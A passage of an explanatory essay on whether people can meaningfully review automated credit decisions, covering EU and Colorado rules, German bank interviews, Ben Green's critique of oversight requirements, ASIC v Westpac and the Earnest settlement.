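Article 14 identifies the right problems, but reviewers who are able to notice an anomaly may still miss it. In the Commission's own experiment, bankers were told that relying on a biased AI might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. A lender could train its reviewers about automation bias and give them a button to reverse the output, and they could still catch few errors.

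Some lenders may also fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and Züger and colleagues found that German banks' own systems mostly work this way. A bureau's statistical score could count as AI even when the bank's software does not. The consumer-credit directive covers both because it refers to automated processing, not AI.

### Colorado and the cost of a review

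Few American laws give a refused borrower anything similar. Colorado passed one in May 2026, Senate Bill 26-189, to replace a 2024 AI law that had not yet taken effect. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers, including lending. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, which National Law Review (2026) summarises.

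A company must tell consumers that it uses such technology and give them further information within 30 days of an adverse decision. They can then ask to see the personal data behind the decision and have mistakes corrected. They can also request "meaningful human review", but only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

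Whether a review is worth its cost depends largely on whose losses are counted. Suppose a review costs the invented bank $30, and one review in ten finds an applicant who should have had a loan, which earns the bank $100. Ten reviews cost $300 and bring in $100, so a bank counting only its own money would decline them all. But if the wrongly refused applicant would have paid $500 more for credit elsewhere, the ten reviews are worth $600, twice their cost. Since the rules list harm to consumers as a factor, the bank's own loss should not be enough to justify refusing a review, though the rules leave room to argue about how much weight that harm deserves.

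The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order restricts its enforcement while a lawsuit continues. The table compares the law with the European rules.

| Law | When it applies | What it provides | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | A prohibition with exceptions; where a contract or consent is the exception, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
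| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | Consumer-credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, a chance to give one's view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness | Systems that staff can monitor and overrule; no individual right to a review | 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences important decisions | Notice, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, with enforcement restricted |

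### Who could look again at a German bank

These laws will work as intended only if the lender has someone suitable to do the review. *Crediting Humans*, another study from the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), adds detail on who does what in German consumer lending. Züger and colleagues held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study covered loans of up to about €1 million.

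A bank's managers set the rules, and its IT staff build them into the software. Front-desk advisers help applicants enter their data correctly. The risk analysts who decide the yellow cases can consider additional criteria and are largely free to reach their own conclusions. Internal and external auditors check the whole process from time to time.

One adviser described a couple who would have been good candidates for a review. The husband had accepted a severance payment because he was about to retire. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the payment was easily enough to live on until then. The software treated him simply as having no income. A reviewer could correct this using the severance agreement and a letter from the pension office, without any special insight into his character.

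Applicants may struggle to get such facts to anybody. One banker pointed out that online forms often have no free-text field where a customer could explain an unusual situation. The directive's right to express a point of view could fill this gap if the explanation reaches someone who can act on it, such as a risk analyst, rather than a front-desk adviser who can only type the same figures into the same form.

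Human discretion did not always help customers. The same study quotes an adviser whose colleagues in the credit department would turn down a sound business customer because another company in that sector had once defaulted. A researcher described a lender that would reject a consumer loan that looked good on paper if an employee had a bad gut feeling. A right to review after a refusal carries less of this risk, since the reviewer can hardly make things worse for the applicant, but a reviewer with the same prejudice may uphold the refusal.

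Some staff also misunderstood the software. Advisers who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. A reviewer who thinks a learning system has assessed the husband's whole situation may hesitate to overrule it. Knowing that the software applied a rule about current income would help the reviewer see why the rule failed.

### What makes a review more than a signature

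European regulators treat human involvement as real only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, according to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*. The Allegheny hotline staff, who overturned many wrong labels, met this standard.

Formal authority to change a decision may not be enough. Züger and colleagues found that a bank's attitude to mistakes affects how willing staff are to depart from a recommendation. If a reviewer approves someone who later defaults, the default appears next to her name in the bank's records, whereas nobody will find out if she upholds a wrongful refusal. If the bank punishes only the mistakes it can see, its reviewers will change very few decisions, however much authority they have.

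The reviewer may also lack the relevant skills. The directive requires lenders to show that they have relevant knowledge and skills as a company, but lets each country decide whether to set requirements for individual employees. A lender could therefore have an excellent risk department and still send review requests to someone who has never worked in it.

Reviewers also need time. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year and one in ten asks for a review. If each review took 30 minutes, roughly what the Chinese small-business lender's underwriters spent with an applicant, the 2,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. At three minutes each, they would take 100 hours. The bank could still truthfully say that a person had looked at every case, but the reviewer would barely have time to read the applicant's letter.

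As in Allegheny, a reviewer also needs information apart from the score, such as the husband's severance agreement. The directive helps by requiring lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and to check it against independent documents where necessary. But it does not specify how thoroughly a reviewer must investigate what an applicant tells her.

It's hard to tell from outside whether reviews are genuine. If a bank upholds 98 per cent of the refusals it reviews, its reviewers may be signing without reading, or its original decisions may be very good. An authority could find out by giving a sample of those files to independent underwriters who don't know the first result. It could also check how many reviewers asked the applicant for more information.

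### Whether oversight rules can do harm

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. His argument starts from evidence that people do this badly, often missing an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes overriding it when it is right.

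If that is so, a requirement for oversight provides false reassurance. A government can introduce a flawed system and answer its critics by pointing to the person overseeing it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on an employee who had little chance of preventing it rather than on the people who chose the system. Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and reject the plan.

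Green was writing about governments, but Article 22 gives lenders a similar incentive. It applies only if a decision is solely automated, so a company can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Züger and colleagues report that Article 22 has led organisations to include people as a formality. The SCHUFA judgment makes this tactic less useful, at least for credit bureaus.

One reply is that people in these systems have jobs other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles, including protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down, and helping people to use the system. An applicant may value the chance to explain herself even if she is still refused. This is a fair point, but it does not help an applicant whose reviewer has no power to approve her application.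 Crootof and her colleagues also criticise laws that require a person to be involved without specifying that person's role.

Another reply accepts much of Green's evidence but not his lack of confidence in oversight. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should require continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, because without such assessment oversight may fail to protect people or even leave them worse off. This comes close to Green's demand for evidence. The AI Act's impact assessment only partly meets that demand, since it requires lenders to describe their human oversight but not to prove that it catches mistakes.

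Green's objection is weaker against a review that an applicant requests. Most of the evidence on failed oversight comes from people who check a stream of outputs with little reason to suspect any one of them. A refused applicant who asks for a review has picked out her own case and may bring a fact that was missing from the file. That should raise the share of wrong decisions among the cases the reviewer sees and so make review more useful. Review on request would not help people who don't know they can complain, or whose refusal looks reasonable because the fault affects everybody's score.

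### A benchmark in place of declared expenses

A right to review also does little about wrongful approvals, because people rarely complain about getting a loan. An Australian case shows how a court may view them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises consumer lending, sued Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, over roughly 260,000 home loans its automated system had assessed between 2011 and 2015. Applicants had declared their living expenses, but the system instead used a standard benchmark of household spending to work out whether they could afford the repayments.

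Suppose a family earns A$8,000 a month, declares expenses of A$4,500, and wants a loan with repayments of A$4,000. By those figures, it would be A$500 short every month. If the software instead uses a benchmark of A$3,000 for such a family's expenses, it calculates a surplus of A$1,000 and approves the loan. Westpac's system sent an application to a person if declared expenses were more than 70 per cent of income. This family's expenses are 56 per cent of its income, so nobody would look at the file.

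In *ASIC v Westpac* (2019), ASIC argued that the law required the bank to use the declared figures. The Federal Court disagreed. The law required Westpac to assess whether a loan would be unsuitable, but did not specify how. The judge, Nye Perram, reasoned that what people spend now is a poor guide to what they need to spend, because someone who dines on wagyu beef and fine shiraz can switch to cheaper food to keep a house. Two of the three judges who heard ASIC's appeal in 2020 upheld his decision.

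Perram's argument is partly convincing, because many families do cut back after buying a home, but it works only for expenses that people can reduce. If the invented family spends the extra A$1,500 on care for a disabled child, the benchmark will understate the spending they can't cut, and the bank could have noticed this only from the declared figure. A European lender would find Westpac's method harder to defend under the new directive, which requires lenders to base their assessment on accurate information about the consumer's own income and expenses.

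### When human discretion is part of the complaint

In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that its scoring model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and said that Earnest had not properly tested its models for discrimination.

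The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained its model on underwriters' arbitrary, discretionary decisions. Such a model is fitted to past approvals rather than repayment, so it can turn the underwriters' habits into a rule for every applicant. The case settled, so no court tested the allegations.

The complaint is relevant to the new review rights because every review produces another human decision that a lender might later use as training data. If reviewers at a German bank kept refusing businesses in a sector where the bank had once lost money, a model trained on those refusals would learn to do the same. The bank could reduce this risk by having reviewers record which fact decided each case, and by training its models on whether borrowers repaid.
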